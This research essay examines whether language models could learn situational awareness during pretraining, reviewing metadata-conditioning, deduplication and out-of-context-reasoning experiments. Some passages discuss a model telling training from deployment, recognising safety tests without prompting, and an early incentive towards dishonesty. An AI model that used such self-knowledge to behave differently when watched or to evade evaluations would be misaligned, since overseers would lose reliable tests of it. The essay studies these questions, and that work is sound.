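*Conditioning Predictive Models* gives a better answer. It accepts that a network can do well in training without keeping track of the simulation hypothesis, and it considers the hope that a network therefore won't use capacity on it. The fear is that a network that searches very broadly for explanations of its data would include this one as a side effect. On that account the two claims are consistent, because a general method of prediction could lead a network to consider the hypothesis even if training doesn't reward doing so.

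Hubinger and colleagues expect a long period without situational awareness, partly because the incentive for it is weak. Pfau's objection makes this less reassuring, since a broad search might produce such awareness without a specific incentive for it. Hubinger and colleagues also recommend collecting data as simply as possible, so that a network can easily represent the real camera. This fits Pfau's expectation about heavy cleaning, since cleaning makes the camera more complicated.

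### What remains once the page is located

Solomonoff induction predicts one long stream, so it has to specify its location only once. A language model is trained on documents in shuffled order and has to work out the origin of each one. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) blocked their networks from using one document to predict the next, which sped up the training of a 1.6-billion-parameter model by 25% and improved its scores. A network trained this way has to infer each document's author, date and website from that document's text.

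Networks infer properties of the text they process, such as who wrote it. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers to predict a document's author, topic and quality from a network's internal activity after at most 100 tokens. For articles by 13 *Guardian* writers, classifiers using the later layers identified the author with 100% accuracy.

Suppose that a network has worked out everything about a document's origin, D. The information that D and facts about the reader, R, together provide about the next token X, given the text so far C, splits into two parts:

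$$I(X; D, R \mid C) = I(X; D \mid C) + I(X; R \mid C, D)$$

The last term is how much the reader's own situation adds to prediction once the reader has located the text. For an ideal predictor, it is zero if R never varies, as the sceptics argue. A real network might still gain from a constant fact, but most facts about itself would not help it predict the text.

| Fact about the reader | What it could add once the page's origin is known | Could an outsider who knew it use it as well? |
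|---|---|---|
| Its corpus ends on a certain date | Rules out later pages | Yes |
| Its corpus leaves out certain pages | Makes some continuations rarer than on the original site | Yes |
| Its corpus contains few duplicates | Makes a second copy of a page less likely | Only with a record of what the network has read |
| Its text arrives as tokens, in pieces of limited length | Rules out some spellings and explains some abrupt breaks | Yes |
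| It resembles the model that wrote the page | Makes its own first guess evidence about the next word | No |
| Its size, maker or server | Almost nothing | There is nothing to use |

The first four rows describe the camera, and the first three are ordinary data curation. Removing duplicates is the least clear case because its effect depends on what the network has already been trained on. The fifth row matters only for model-written text. Apart from these cases, knowing about the network being trained adds very little. Hubinger and colleagues themselves expect a network to model a writer's immediate surroundings in more detail than distant parts of the world, and the data centre where the network is trained is very distant from most writers.

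A date limit shows how curation can still matter after a page has been located. Let "kept" mean that the page made it into the corpus. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(x \mid D, \text{kept}) = P(x \mid D)\,\frac{P(\text{kept} \mid x, D)}{P(\text{kept} \mid D)}$$

If a website published equally many pages in each year from 2016 to 2025, a corpus that ends with 2020 could include only pages from the first five years. When one of those pages is about to state its year, and nothing earlier on the page indicates it, a reader who knows only the site's history would assign each of the ten years a probability of 10%, for a loss of 2.30 nats. A reader who also knows when the corpus ends would assign 20% to each of the first five years, for a loss of 1.61 nats. The 0.69-nat reduction comes from a fact about the corpus, so an outsider who knew the cutoff would get it too. A network could also learn to assign the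 later years little probability simply because they never come up in training.

Hubinger and colleagues describe the time of collection as a hidden variable that a language model has to estimate. They also report informal tests where an early GPT-3.5 model judged whether newspaper articles were authentic. The model often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, which suggests it had some information about when its data ended. But that information was patchy at best, since the model could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. The model had also been through post-training, so the tests provide little evidence about what it had learned from pretraining alone.

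### Telling networks where each page comes from

Researchers can measure how much knowing a document's source helps a network by giving the network the source. Gao and colleagues put the name of the source website in front of each document for the first 90% of training. They computed the loss only on the document, so the network was not trained to predict the name. For the last 10%, they removed the names so that the finished model could work without them.

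A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained in this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten tasks, compared with 55.7% after ordinary training. Ordinary training took 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so by this measure the labels reduced the data needed by a third. They did not lower the loss on unlabelled text. Perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, was 13.3 with the method and 13.2 without it, corresponding to losses of about 2.588 and 2.580 nats. The ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens reached a perplexity of 12.9. Each figure comes from a single training run.

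Gao and colleagues also replaced each website's name with a fixed random string, and the average score stayed at 56.7%. The labels therefore only had to show which documents came from the same site. The average fell to 56.2% when the labels gave only the ending of the address, such as "org".

A model that saw labels throughout training came to rely on them, and scored only 50.3% when tested without them. Labels could also steer the finished model. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with a trivia site's address and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

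Other kinds of label have had less effect. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Throughout training, they labelled 90% of the text and left the other 10% unlabelled. The label was the page's full web address, a score for its educational quality, or its topic and format, such as "health" and "knowledge article".

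Only the web address made the training loss fall faster. With it, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match the task scores of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. The advantage appeared when the prompt contained five worked examples (47.8% against 46.7%) but almost disappeared without them (46.9% against 46.7%). Topic, format and quality labels did not clearly improve the scores in either case. Combining the quality score with the web address gave a lower score than ordinary training, 46.1% with examples. Fan and colleagues also tried Gao and colleagues' method and found no gain over ordinary training, though their data and tests differed from those Gao and colleagues used.

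Part of the difference between labels may come from how much information they can hold. The upper limit from the sceptics' argument, the uncertainty about the fact itself, also applies to a label's total saving over a document of n tokens:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} I(X_t; D \mid X_{<t}) = I(X_{1:n}; D) \le H(D) \le \ln(\text{number of possible labels})$$

The 24 topics and 24 formats make 576 combinations, so knowing both can reduce the loss by at most 6.36 nats per document, or 0.006 per token in a 1,000-token document. The quality score had three values, which limits its reduction to 1.10 nats per document, or 0.001 per token. Neither reduction would be easy to see on a plot of the training loss. The limit is larger for a full web address, which often contains words from the page's title.

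Locating each document can lower the total loss far more than locating the reader, because the reader has to be located only once. A corpus of a trillion tokens, in documents of 1,000 tokens, contains a billion documents. A label that saves up to 6.36 nats per document could therefore save up to 6.36 billion nats in total. The 80 bits that locate the data stream in the earlier example amount to about 55 nats for the whole corpus.

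### Finer labels and labels that carry no information

In *Beyond URLs*, the follow-up to that experiment, Fan and colleagues tried more detailed labels. They replaced the three quality levels with two-digit scores, from about 25 to 50, and had a language model describe each page's topic and format freely instead of choosing from a list. They also put the same five new tokens, which carried no information about the page, in front of most passages.

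| Label | Most it could save an ideal predictor, per document | Average score on nine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 46.7% |
| Quality, three levels | 1.10 nats | 46.6% |
| Topic and format, 576 types | 6.36 nats | 46.7% |
| Quality, two digits | About 3.3 nats | 47.3% |
| Topic and format, free description | No fixed limit | 47.3% |
| Full web address | No fixed limit | 47.7% |
| The same five tokens | 0 | 47.1% |

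Labels that carry more information don't always produce better task scores. Two-digit quality scores beat the 576 types although they can hold less information, and five uninformative tokens brought a small gain. Fan and colleagues found that the network distributed its attention over the five tokens differently for documents of high, medium and low quality, although it was not told the quality. It had apparently used the tokens to help organise what it inferred about a page.

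Of the labels that improved the task scores, only the web address made the training loss fall visibly faster. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the network copying words from the address when it predicts the text. Copying may not be the whole explanation, because they also report that adding only the "https" at the start of the address, which contains nothing worth copying, made the loss fall about as fast, though it did not improve the task scores.

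News articles provide cleaner evidence that knowing a document's location lowers prediction loss. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news, with or without labels giving each article's web address, country and continent. They measured perplexity on the article text alone. Models that had the labels in both training and testing had the lowest perplexity, and models that had them at only one stage fell between those and models that never had them. The web address alone gave most of the benefit.

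Mukherjee and colleagues also asked the same question about each of two countries, such as when the school year starts. Both models saw the country in the prompt. The three-billion-parameter model trained with labels shifted towards the right answer for both countries in 24.1% of pairs, compared with 21.4% for the one trained without them. But labels could not make up for missing text. When the researchers left a continent out of the training data, perplexity on its news rose with or without labels.

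Developers have since used source labels to train large released models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model trained with labels for content type, language, subject area and source in front of each example. The developers first trained it to predict the labels as well as the text. They later counted only the loss on the text, assuming that the model had by then learned to use the labels.

### From source labels to self-location

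None of these labels contains information about the network itself. A human guesser could also use "British newspaper, 2019", and the random strings helped even though they didn't name the websites they stood for. The experiments support the claim that networks benefit from locating documents, but they don't show that a network would benefit from locating itself. The 33% and 40% reductions in training data also can't be used to estimate the benefit of self-knowledge. They were measured by task scores rather than prediction loss, and they came from giving the network a new fact about each page, whereas self-knowledge would have to help without any new facts about the page.

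The quality scores come closest to testing knowledge of curation. Fan and colleagues used a corpus whose makers had kept only pages with a rounded score of three or more, so the label gave the network the number that had decided whether a page was included. Even the two-digit version of the label did not visibly speed up the fall in training loss. But that version could save at most about 0.003 nats per token on a 1,000-token document, and the comparison would have missed a saving as small as the 0.0002 nats assumed earlier. The comparison also tested knowledge of each page's score, not knowledge of the rule that removed pages below three.

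## Whether a fact about the training process beats a habit learned from the data

Removing duplicates, unlike setting a date limit, affects the next word in a way that depends on what the network has already read. This makes it a good case for testing whether a network gains by applying a description of training to itself or just learns the same regularity from examples.

### Pfau's story about duplicates

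Jacob Pfau worked through such a case in *Early situational awareness and its implications, a story* (2023). He wanted to show that a network could begin to use facts about its own situation without advanced planning, and that abilities GPT-3.5 probably already had would be enough.

The story assumes that the network trains on its corpus in a single pass. The makers of the corpus have removed repeated stretches of K tokens, but many passages still match for K − 1 tokens and then differ. The corpus also contains several descriptions of how this was done. The network can follow instructions and roughly recall text from earlier in training. For some passages, it recalls both that it has seen the first K − 1 tokens and which token came next. Pfau did not expect any real training run to meet these assumptions exactly.

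At some point the network processes a passage that begins with the same K − 1 tokens as an earlier one. Normally it would predict the memorized ending, but this time it also retrieves a description of how the makers removed duplicates, perhaps because both passages discuss that subject. It applies the description as if it were an instruction and moves probability away from the memorized ending. The loss falls, so training strengthens whatever produced the adjustment. As this happens on more passages, the network checks for repeats more often, until it does so regardless of topic.

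Pfau calls the resulting rule "anti-inductive" because having seen one thing follow another becomes a reason not to expect it again. If the two passages make different claims at the last token, training also rewards the network for contradicting the earlier one, which Pfau regards as an early incentive towards dishonesty. The rule could also help a network distinguish training from use, because users often paste in well-known texts, and a long verbatim repeat would therefore suggest that training is over.

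### What the rule would save

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) used a program to find stretches of at least 50 tokens that two documents shared and cut them from one of the two.

Suppose that a network has read 49 tokens followed by token A, and now reads the same 49 tokens in another document. If A came next, the two documents would share 50 tokens and the program would have cut the stretch. So the next token can't be A. If the network had given A a probability of q, it can set this to zero and scale up all the other probabilities by 1/(1 − q). Whichever token turns out to be the true one, the saving is

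$$\text{saving} = -\ln(1-q)$$

If the network gave A a probability of 0.6 and the true token 0.1, ruling out A should raise the true token's probability to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. This lowers the loss by 0.92 nats, from 2.30 to 1.39.

The saving depends on q, the probability the network gave the old ending. It would be 4.6 nats at q = 0.99 but only 0.05 nats at q = 0.05. A network that hasn't retained the earlier passage therefore has little to gain, and it couldn't identify which token to rule out anyway. Removing duplicates from the training text also makes such memorisation rarer. Lee and colleagues found that models trained on the deduplicated text reproduced memorised passages ten times less often.

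If there is one such case per million tokens (an invented figure), the average saving over the corpus is about one millionth of a nat per token. Under the corrected Chinchilla fit, a run of 1.4 trillion tokens would need about 0.003% more data, or some 47 million tokens, to lower the loss by the same amount. The saving is less than half the smallest one in the earlier table of invented values.

### A habit that does the same job

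A commenter on the story raised the main objection, which was that they thought training would favour learning the right strategy directly in this example. A network can learn that long verbatim matches tend to end differently without learning that it is in training or that anyone removed anything.

The cleaned text would give it plenty of practice. Suppose that, among the matches that survive, every length from 40 to 49 tokens is equally common. A match that has reached 45 tokens must then end at 45, 46, 47, 48 or 49, so it has a one in five chance of breaking off at the next token. In general, the chance after L tokens is

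$$P(\text{match ends next}) = \frac{1}{50 - L}$$

It rises from 10% at 40 tokens to 50% at 48 and 100% at 49. The network can therefore learn to rely on its memory gradually less as a match gets longer, and doesn't have to learn an abrupt cutoff at the fiftieth token. Some matches also end in predictable places. Much of the near-duplicate text that Lee and colleagues found in web pages was computer-generated and differed only in names, places or dates. For instance, two flight advertisements were almost identical except for the airports and months. A network that has learned the template can predict where the wording will change.

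Using the description is harder. According to the commenter, to make a single prediction the network has to retrieve the description, work out what it implies, represent the current passage in a form it can compare with those implications, and still have enough processing left to act on the result. Pfau replied that GPT-3.5 could probably do the last two already, because following any instruction requires them. He also expected a network to store often-repeated text in a compressed form that kept its meaning, but he was less sure that networks had a general ability to work out consequences.

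Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, measured how many examples a description can replace. They first trained Qwen3-14B on the code of 100 invented arithmetic functions with worked examples, to teach it how code relates to behaviour. They then trained it on the code of 100 other functions, without examples. When asked to apply these functions by name, it got 37% of the answers right. For a new function, training on the code worked about as well as training on up to 100 examples. Without the first stage, learning to predict a function's code taught the model little or nothing about how to apply it.

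In Pfau's case, even a description as useful as 100 examples would soon lose its advantage. At one example per million tokens, the network sees 100 examples in its first 100 million tokens, which is 0.007% of a run of 1.4 trillion, and 1.4 million examples by the end. The description may also come too late to help, since the network has to understand it before it can use it.

The explicit fact would be more likely to help where one rule implies many regularities that each have few examples. For instance, a network might never learn from the text alone that a particular rare phrase was missing, but a published list of thousands of banned phrases could cover them all. The commenter similarly conceded that if a document about the corpus kept proving useful, a network might come to believe its other statements before seeing any evidence for them.

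A consequence that comes up once in 100 billion tokens appears only 14 times in the run, which may be too few for the network to form a habit. But such rare cases contribute very little to the average loss. If a rule saved 0.92 nats each time, it would have to cover about 22 million such consequences to save 0.0002 nats per token, the figure in the first row of the earlier table.

Facts and habits can also work together. Cook and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ciphers that shift letters along the alphabet. When the training examples favoured certain shifts, the model did worse on others. Training on the cipher's code gave more even results across shifts, and training on both worked best. A network that had already learned a habit might likewise predict better with a description of its training in unusual cases that its examples had not covered, though those cases would be a small part of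 the loss.

### Independent samples and real corpora

Pfau also noted that the argument depends on training passages not being independent of one another. If each passage is drawn independently from the same source, what the network has already read doesn't change which passage comes next, and the incentive may disappear. Pfau thanked the researcher Julian Michael for pressing him on this difficulty.

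If exactly two documents in a corpus contain the same stretch of 49 tokens, one might continue with A and the other with B. When the training program picks documents at random and may repeat them, A and B are equally likely each time the stretch appears, and the lowest possible loss is 0.69 nats. When the program uses each document only once, a network that has retained the information that A already appeared can predict B with certainty, and its loss on B is zero. A single pass over a cleaned corpus uses each document once, so it can create an incentive to learn that documents already seen won't return. A second pass would make that rule false, because A would appear again.

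Developers do often pass over most of their data only once, but the way they remove duplicates is messier than in the story. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes the steps in detail:

- A global search for exact copies of whole documents cut the web corpus from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion.
- A method called MinHash, which compares short signatures computed from each document's text, found near-copies and left 9.8 billion.
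- A search for repeated stretches of 500 bytes or more removed another 14% of the text.

Only the last step resembles Pfau's rule. MinHash doesn't forbid any particular next token, though it does make it less likely that a whole page will closely follow an earlier one. In the version that Lee and colleagues used, the chance of flagging two documents as a possible match was

$$P(\text{flagged}) = 1 - (1 - s^{20})^{450}$$

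where s is the share of five-token sequences that the documents have in common, out of all those in either. This gives 99.5% at s = 0.8 but only 30% at s = 0.7. A network would have to learn a tendency instead of a strict rule.

The search for repeated stretches was also incomplete, because the Olmo developers divided the corpus into 57 parts and searched each one separately. If they assigned documents to parts at random, a stretch that occurred in just two documents had a 1 in 57 chance of having both copies in the same part, so about 98% of such pairs would survive. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) had already observed in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* that imperfect removal leaves repeated sentences, paragraphs and whole documents in the training data.

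The Olmo developers then deliberately restored some repetition, using up to seven copies of the documents they rated highest. This is a serious problem for Pfau's rule. Suppose a network cuts the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.01. Its loss falls by 0.91 nats if the passage ends differently, but rises by 4.09 nats if the passage is another copy of the same document. The rule would lower the average loss only if fewer than about 18% of the passages the network recalled in this way were true repeats. In a corpus with deliberate copies, the share could easily be higher, since a network memorizes repeated documents best.

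Other developers also do this. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a Portuguese corpus whose makers kept one document from each group of near-copies and gave it a weight based on the group's size, so that developers can repeat it in training. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026), by contrast, describes removing both near-copies and exact repeats of shorter fragments.

A corpus also can't contain a description its makers published later. The web pages in the Olmo 3 corpus end in December 2024, a year before the report came out. The network could have learned of the 50-token threshold that Lee and colleagues used, but that would have misled it, because the Olmo 3 threshold of 500 bytes still allowed repeats of 50 to 110 tokens, at the corpus's average of about 4.5 bytes per token.

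Pfau suggested testing the idea on small artificial corpora that are cleaned by some procedure and also contain an explanation of it. Nobody appears to have published such a test. One version would train two networks on the same cleaned text, give only one of them the explanation, and compare their losses at the token where long matches have to end. If the improvement comes only from a habit learned from the data, both networks should improve at the same rate. A third network could be trained on an explanation that gives the wrong threshold. Worse predictions between the stated threshold and the true one would show that the network was applying the explanation to its own input.

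### Relying on sources that proved reliable

Pfau's story requires a network to accept a description as true before the network has any reason to act on it. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) found that training can make a network more receptive to some statements than to others, even when this brings no immediate gain.

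In one experiment, researchers replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with random aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two kinds of text: definitions, which stated whom an alias stood for, and question-answer pairs, which gave facts about the person under that alias. Each definition began with one of two random strings. Definitions that began with the first string always agreed with the answers, so they helped the model predict those answers, while definitions that began with the second never agreed.

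The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, all of them correct, whichever string they began with. The model still answered later questions better when the definition had begun with the string that had been reliable before. This preference could not have lowered the loss in this training stage, because the text contained no questions. The losses on the two kinds of definition were also almost identical.

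In this experiment, the network had apparently learned a habit of learning rather than a fact about sources. Simple classifiers could not identify from the model's internal activity which string had introduced an alias, so when the model answered, it was probably not retrieving the fact that a definition came from a good source. The researchers suggest that earlier training had set the weights so that learning a reliable-looking definition also improved the answers to related questions. Consistent with this, the effect grew with model size and weakened when each update averaged over more examples, although larger batches also worsened the model's overall performance.

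The effect was small, and the researchers could not explain one result that didn't fit. On direct questions about who an alias stood for, definitions with a completely new string led to better results than definitions with the reliable string. The reliable string still led to better results than the unreliable one on these questions.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that a model could acquire situational awareness if it trains on accounts of how developers train similar models. It might learn to rely on sources such as research papers. That would explain how the model came to accept the accounts as true, but it would still need to connect them with its own input.

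A later paper, *Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025), casts doubt on how far the effect extends. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 40,000 synthetic documents per false claim. Whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none made no difference to how far the models accepted the claim. Stating the claim clearly and consistently mattered much more. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief on some tests, but the rewriting also made the documents more generic.

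The two experiments don't directly contradict each other, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues taught the model which string to rely on, while Slocum and colleagues depended on whatever the model had already learned about institutions. When thousands of documents repeat the same claim, the source may also add little. In the discussion of his essay *Alignment pretraining could backfire* (2026), Alexandre Variengien pointed out that both experiments were small. He put them at roughly 2 million and 20 million tokens, compared with 11 billion tokens of synthetic text in one alignment pretraining project, and knew of no good study at that larger scale.

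Models also judge sources poorly when the source appears in the prompt. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), how much models changed their answers barely correlated with a source's reliability (0.03) or popularity (0.07). In one version of the test, models rated each source before responding. Their changes then correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, which were often wrong, and at only 0.09 with actual reliability.

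### A trace of when the network learned something

A network may also carry information about its training that was not stated in its training data. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, gave 16,000 famous people random aliases and divided them into six similar groups. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions and answers about each group in turn, and recorded its internal activity on new questions about the same aliases. The average activity for each group, projected onto a plane, lay along a straight line in the order of training.

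A simple classifier could distinguish aliases in the first group from those in the last with about 90% accuracy, including aliases the researchers had not used to build it. The model could also learn to use this information. In a version with two groups, the researchers trained it to identify which stage an alias came from, and it was right for 79.8% of the aliases left out of that extra training. Guessing would give 50% in both cases.

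The trace mostly reflects how recently the model trained on a group. When the researchers trained the model on an earlier group again, that group's average moved to the recent end of the line. Training on a group for longer moved its average in the same direction. Differences in the model's confidence or in the overall strength of its internal activity did not fully explain the trace.

A lower loss probably did not produce this encoding of when the model learned something. Knowing when it learned something would help a network if related documents tended to appear close together in training, because recent material would then be more useful for predicting the next document. For example, a network trained on news in date order would predict better if it favoured what it had learned most recently. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger consider this explanation but find it less plausible for their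 result. The lines from four separate fine-tuning runs were roughly parallel, which suggests that the model already encoded time this way after pretraining, where developers normally shuffle the documents. In a well-shuffled corpus, knowing when it learned a fact does not help the network predict the next token.

The researchers also trained the model for 30 more passes on all six groups mixed together. Nothing in this training rewarded keeping the groups apart, but the classifier could still distinguish the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy. They suggest that gradient descent may leave a distinction in place if it does no harm. If so, a network can retain information about its own history even if this doesn't improve its predictions and it was never trained on text about AI.

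This information is far from enough to support Pfau's story. The model reported the training stage only after the researchers had trained it to, and there is no evidence that it uses the trace in ordinary prediction. The trace was also much weaker for individual pieces of text. When the researchers put every alias in both stages but with different questions, classifiers correctly identified which stage had contained a particular question only about 60% of the time, and after mixed training they could not identify it at all.

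## Whether separately learned facts can combine into self-knowledge

Pfau's story about duplicates requires a network to learn a fact from one document and apply it while predicting another that doesn't mention it. Researchers have tested this ability with simpler facts, most of them invented. They call it out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses facts from its training that are absent from the prompt, without writing out intermediate steps.

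Berglund and colleagues proposed out-of-context reasoning as a building block of situational awareness. To recognize a safety test the first time it encountered one, a model would have to recall papers about the test that the prompt didn't mention. The researchers also wanted an ability they could measure in small models and extrapolate to larger ones, since situational awareness might appear without warning. They excluded written reasoning because overseers could read it and intervene. This restriction also fits pretraining, where a network predicts each token of a fixed text and cannot write notes first.

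### Chatbots known only from descriptions

Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots, each with its own task. Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, and Quokka replies to everything with the same sentence about being helpful, harmless and honest. They fine-tuned base models from the GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 families on descriptions of these seven chatbots, but not on any examples of their replies. They then gave a model a chatbot's name and a question, such as one about the weather. If the name was Pangolin, the model had to reply in German, although the prompt didn't mention German.

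In the first version, the training text repeated one description of each chatbot 300 times. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, got at most 6% of the answers right, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. The researchers attributed the difference to noise in the grading. They then had ChatGPT write 300 different versions of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and accuracy rose to 17%.

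They did not establish why paraphrases help, but one likely reason is word order. They found that a model trained on a sentence of the form "Smith was the mayor of Icardsville" became no more likely to give Smith's name when asked who the mayor was. Paraphrases state a fact in both directions. A large corpus also states well-known facts in both directions, but it may describe the filtering of a particular dataset in only a few places.

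The researchers also added 50 examples of each of three other chatbots doing their tasks. The examples had no effect without paraphrases, but using both worked better than using paraphrases alone. The table gives the accuracy of the four GPT-3 models with both paraphrases and examples.

| GPT-3 model | All seven tasks | Fixed sentence | Antonyms | Calling codes | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
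| Ada (smallest) | 10% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Babbage | 14% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Curie | 29% | 90% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Davinci (largest) | 37% | 100% | 70% | 60% | 0% |

Larger models did better, but the two smallest got most of their score from the fixed sentence, which requires little more than associating a name with a phrase. When a reader of the paper raised this problem, the researchers pointed to a second set of tasks without the fixed sentence, where Babbage still beat Ada. Given enough data, even the smallest models could recall the descriptions of what a chatbot does, but they were much worse at acting on them.

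Results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. No GPT-3 model answered in German with the prompt used for the table, but with another wording the models answered in German on most questions in a harder version of the test. The harder prompt contained only an alias, such as "Latent's AI assistant", so the model had to combine the document about German, which had no keywords in common with the prompt, with the fact that Latent made Pangolin, which was in separate documents. The best average accuracy over all seven tasks was 9%, from a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters, and accuracy on the tasks other than German was mostly near zero.

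These results all came from fine-tuning on small datasets full of relevant text. Accuracy dropped only modestly when the researchers mixed in ordinary web pages to make up 80% of the data, but relevant documents would be far rarer than one in five in a real pretraining corpus. Berglund and colleagues note that a larger and more varied corpus could make the right document harder to retrieve, but could also give the network richer knowledge to connect it with.

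### When a description helps a model find a reward

In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues tested whether a description could help a model during reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned two copies of a LLaMA model with seven billion parameters on chatbot descriptions, but left out Pangolin's for one of them. Both copies then had to say how Pangolin would review a film, and the training program scored each reply y by

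$$R(y) = \text{sentiment}(y) + 10 \cdot \text{German}(y)$$

Sentiment ran from 0 to 1, and the last term was 1 for a reply in German and 0 otherwise. After 500 updates, the copy trained on text about Pangolin replied in German 88% of the time and averaged a reward of 9.16. The other copy never received the bonus and learned to write glowing reviews in English, averaging about 0.95.

The description mattered because reinforcement learning rewards a model only for what it tries, so a model that never tries German can't learn that German is rewarded. In pretraining, the corpus supplies the true next token whatever the network predicted. A network can therefore learn a surprising regularity from examples without a description, and this result probably overstates what a description would add in pretraining. Even in this experiment, the researchers concluded that the description mattered for finding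 the bonus and that the model did not use it afterwards. Once German had been rewarded, the model tended to use it for other chatbots as well, though far less often.

### Imitation without a sense of self

A reader objected that this kind of test measures how well a model can learn about a character and then play it. A model can play Pangolin without believing that it is Pangolin, or having any concept of itself. The researchers agreed, and said that their setup would have made no sense as a test of self-knowledge, because they had asked each model to play several chatbots, none of which was GPT-3 or LLaMA.

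In most of the tests, the prompt also names the character, so the model doesn't have to infer which description applies. A network in pretraining would have no such help, because a typical document, such as a recipe page, doesn't name the corpus it belongs to or the network being trained on it. The network would have to start from the features of the text and infer the situation that explains them.

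Philosophers call this kind of inference abduction. If the lawn is wet, it has probably rained, unless the day was dry and there is a sprinkler. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested abduction in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 300 questions and answers about each of three chatbots named Pangolin, Albatross and Axolotl. Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training text contained no examples of the chatbots' behavior. The researchers then started a conversation with replies in one chatbot's style, presented them as the model's own, and asked the model its name.

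GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time before it saw any replies, and at least 84% of the time after seeing one or more in German. It did not reliably recognise Albatross or Axolotl, and replies full of vowels made it less likely to give Axolotl's name. GPT-4o mini failed on all three chatbots. The evidence for abduction in this test therefore comes from one model recognising one chatbot, which had the very conspicuous trait of answering in German. GPT-4o is not Pangolin, so the answer counted as correct identified the character that fitted the conversation but was false as a statement about the model.

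A second experiment is more relevant to pretraining. Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies in which a growing share of the words began with vowels. A copy first trained on the chatbot descriptions reached 50% after four rounds, while a copy without that training needed all seven. The descriptions apparently made it easier to learn a pattern from examples, as self-knowledge would have to do to lower prediction loss. But the experiment measured the share of such words in the replies, not the loss, and GPT-4o mini showed no such effect.

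By contrast, GPT-4o was most likely to call itself Axolotl after two rounds. By the sixth, it did so less often than before training, although it still wrote like Axolotl. The researchers suggest that it may have been forgetting the descriptions. If so, a fact can help a model learn a habit that persists as the model forgets the fact.

### Facts that no document states

The chatbot experiments all supply a description in words, but a network's own situation might be implicit in thousands of pages, none of which states it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether models could infer facts from many training documents without being trained on those facts directly. For example, one document might give the distance between an unnamed city and Madrid. Many places are that far from Madrid, but adding the distances to several other known cities leaves only one possibility. The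 models could combine such clues, and could even answer questions about the typical food of places that the training text had not identified.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar result from Betley and colleagues about models' own behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned models to make choices that fitted a pattern, such as always taking the riskier option. When asked about themselves, some of the models described themselves as risky.

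These experiments bear on the by-product view because the fine-tuning trained the models to predict distances or make choices, not to state the underlying fact, yet they could state it anyway. So a network can learn a usable fact without a gradient signal aimed at that fact, as long as the fact helps explain examples that do affect the loss. Being a language model explains very little about which word comes next in a recipe, whereas a taste for risk explains every choice in the dataset used to instill it.

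### Chaining two facts learned apart

Self-location requires a network to link facts together. It would have to connect the page to the idea of a training corpus, and then connect that idea to something that is true of training corpora. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested the simplest kind of chain. They invented 693 sets of facts of the form "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", put the two facts in separate documents, and asked where Russ's spouse was born.

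They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B Instruct, on 30 wordings of each question and answer. For 450 of the sets, the training data also included the combined question, so that the models could learn to combine the facts. On the other 243 sets, all the models recalled the individual facts. They answered the combined questions well when they could write out their reasoning, but no better than chance when they could not.

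For the two models where the researchers could measure it, the loss on the right answers was almost the same as on answers shuffled between questions. Combining the two facts therefore gave almost no improvement in prediction, even though the models had learned both. If self-knowledge in pretraining worked like this, a network could learn how developers filter a corpus and what its own input looks like without combining the two to lower its loss.

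Balesni and colleagues tested whether the failure came from the order in which the network retrieves the two facts. A transformer processes text in layers, so it can't use Hay to look up a birthplace if it retrieves Hay only after the layers that store the birthplace. They trained the first fact into the early layers and the second into the later ones, but this didn't help. Adding a training signal that rewarded the network for representing Hay partway through its layers didn't help either. They suspect that the network represents Hay in one form as an answer and needs another form to start a new lookup.

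The chain did work under other conditions:

- *Both facts in one training document.* Models then answered some combined questions, though distracting text between the facts could lower accuracy.
- *Both facts in the prompt.* Models could combine them without any fine-tuning, even among ten unrelated sets.
- *One invented fact and one from pretraining.* After learning that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, a model could sometimes say who created Scala. Llama 3 8B Instruct got about 20% of such questions right, and its loss fell well below the level of random answers.

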